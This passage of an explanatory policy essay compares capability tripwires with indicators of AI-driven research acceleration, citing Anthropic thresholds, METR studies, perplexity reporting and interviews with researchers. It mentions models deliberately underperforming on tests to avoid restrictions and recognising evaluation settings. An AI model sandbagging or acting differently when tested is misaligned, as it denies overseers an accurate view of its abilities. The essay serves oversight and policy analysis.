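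The threshold doesn't seem to have caused this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that on 26 October, two weeks before declaring the threshold met, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month to improve security. Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders never saw the original start date or any other evidence that could confirm the delay. But false statements to investors carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe Anthropic really moved the date.

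Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build the next one is closer to a tripwire, because it applies automatically whenever the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security research during the wait, but it decides which projects qualify. Training a model to grade proofs more accurately, for example, could be classified either way.

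### Comparing the two approaches

The table compares ability tripwires with indicators of who does the work and how fast models improve.

| | Ability tripwire | Indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning time | Potentially long, but short if models outgrow the test | Potentially long for who does the work, and often short for the speed of progress |
| False alarms | A model passes the test but can't do the real job | AI does more of the work, or progress speeds up for another reason, without any self-improvement |
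| Ease of gaming | A developer can choose an easy or hard test, and a model may recognise it | A developer can redefine categories, baselines or causes |
| Visibility to outsiders | Good for released models, poor for internal ones | Mostly poor without an audit |
| Clarity of the response | High if the company has committed to a specific step | Low unless someone attaches a step |

Warning time depends on what an indicator measures. A record of who writes the grading could change months before a model's scores improve, while a change in the speed of progress takes time to show up. After three months, a trend of 29 points a year is only 3.5 points ahead of a trend of 15 points a year, and a company could easily mistake that lead for one unusually good model. After six months the lead is 7 points. Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 for a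 later model, and METR's estimate in November was 1.9.

Passing a test can raise a false alarm when the test is easier than the job. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model can also deliberately do badly on a test to avoid triggering restrictions if it knows what the test is for. METR describes a November 2026 study of 55 tests in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of good behaviour from tests of ability, often because the setting looked fake. The study doesn't show that the models used this knowledge to hide their abilities.

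Developers can game both approaches, since they usually write the definitions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), August edition, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as replacing a test that has become too easy for its models. But if it revises the threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is improving the threshold or avoiding crossing it.

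One newly proposed indicator would be harder to manipulate through lenient grading. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models in their initial training has improved, and has asked other companies to do the same so that everyone can judge the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives the $N$ actual tokens in a passage the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

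$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. No person or AI system has to judge the predictions, because they can be checked against the text itself. To compare results, companies would still need to use the same text, keep it out of training and allow for differences in how their models divide words into tokens. Perplexity would also miss much of what models learn later through reinforcement learning, where AI-written grading matters most.

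### The best case for each

The strongest argument for ability tripwires is that they can prompt a company to act before any harm occurs. A company can test a model before letting thousands of copies run its research, but it can observe faster progress only after the research has happened. A tripwire also applies to a specific model, so the company knows which model to restrict. When Anthropic met its results threshold because of what it expected from future models, it had no single model to hold back.

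These indicators are most valuable when the danger doesn't depend on one model reaching a particular level of capability. Burtsev argues that feedback could become self-sustaining at almost any level. A company can also organise many moderately capable agents into a productive research team, even if none of them could pass a test of whether it can replace a researcher. And if a company stops reviewing AI-written grading, people lose some control over what its models learn, whether or not progress speeds up.

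AI researchers don't clearly favour one approach. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including current and former employees of leading AI companies, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

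Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher explained that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to capture. It can also be hard to tell whether a public goal has been met, as with OpenAI's research intern. FutureSearch estimated only a 43% chance that the September announcement satisfied the original goal, partly because the goal called for an "autonomous" system.

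One researcher at a leading company predicted that verifying compliance with red lines would be "a nightmare". Another thought that a line set too early could block beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless. But a former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness is a good argument for a crude rule when a company has a strong incentive to explain away a subtler warning.

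Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it. The main ideas were compulsory reports on how far companies have automated AI research, more information about models used only internally, and continued human oversight. Internal use matters because half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected them to release such models.

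A researcher at a leading company also suggested a threshold related to AI-written grading. The researcher thought that self-improvement would require a model to evaluate and rank its own answers, and that human time would stop being a major constraint once models could do this. Two other participants thought the hard part of coming up with research ideas was telling good ones from bad. This suggests making a model's ability to grade research a separate tripwire and testing for it, as well as recording how much of the grading the model does.

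The study is a useful source of arguments but a poor guide to how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the sample wasn't random. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds.

### Using both

A company can use the two approaches together and act when either one raises an alarm. Suppose an ability test and an indicator each detect a real problem 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

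| Rule | Real problems detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act if either gives a warning | 96% | 19% |
| Act only if both give a warning | 64% | 1% |

The first rule suits steps that take little effort, such as an audit of the training records, because a false alarm does little harm. The second suits disruptive steps, such as a halt to training, but it would miss about a third of real problems. In practice, the mistakes would be less independent if the same company ran the test and collected the indicator, so an outside evaluator should handle at least one.

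For AI-written grading, a company could promise an outside audit if more than half of its scored training answers were graded using criteria and checks that no person had reviewed. If the model that wrote them also passed a secret test of grading frontier research, the company would have to wait before using it to train a successor. If the model failed the test while the company was already relying on its unreviewed grading, the company should stop using it as a grader.

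The law doesn't yet require companies to publish the figures such a rule would need. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but largely lets them choose the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The EU's voluntary code of practice treats the ability to automate AI research as something to consider when assessing serious risks. Signatories report their assessments to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. None of the three specifically requires a company to disclose how much of its grading is written by AI systems or how much of it people review.

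The mandatory reporting that OpenAI has called for could fill this gap, but only if the law defined the terms, including what counts as a review.
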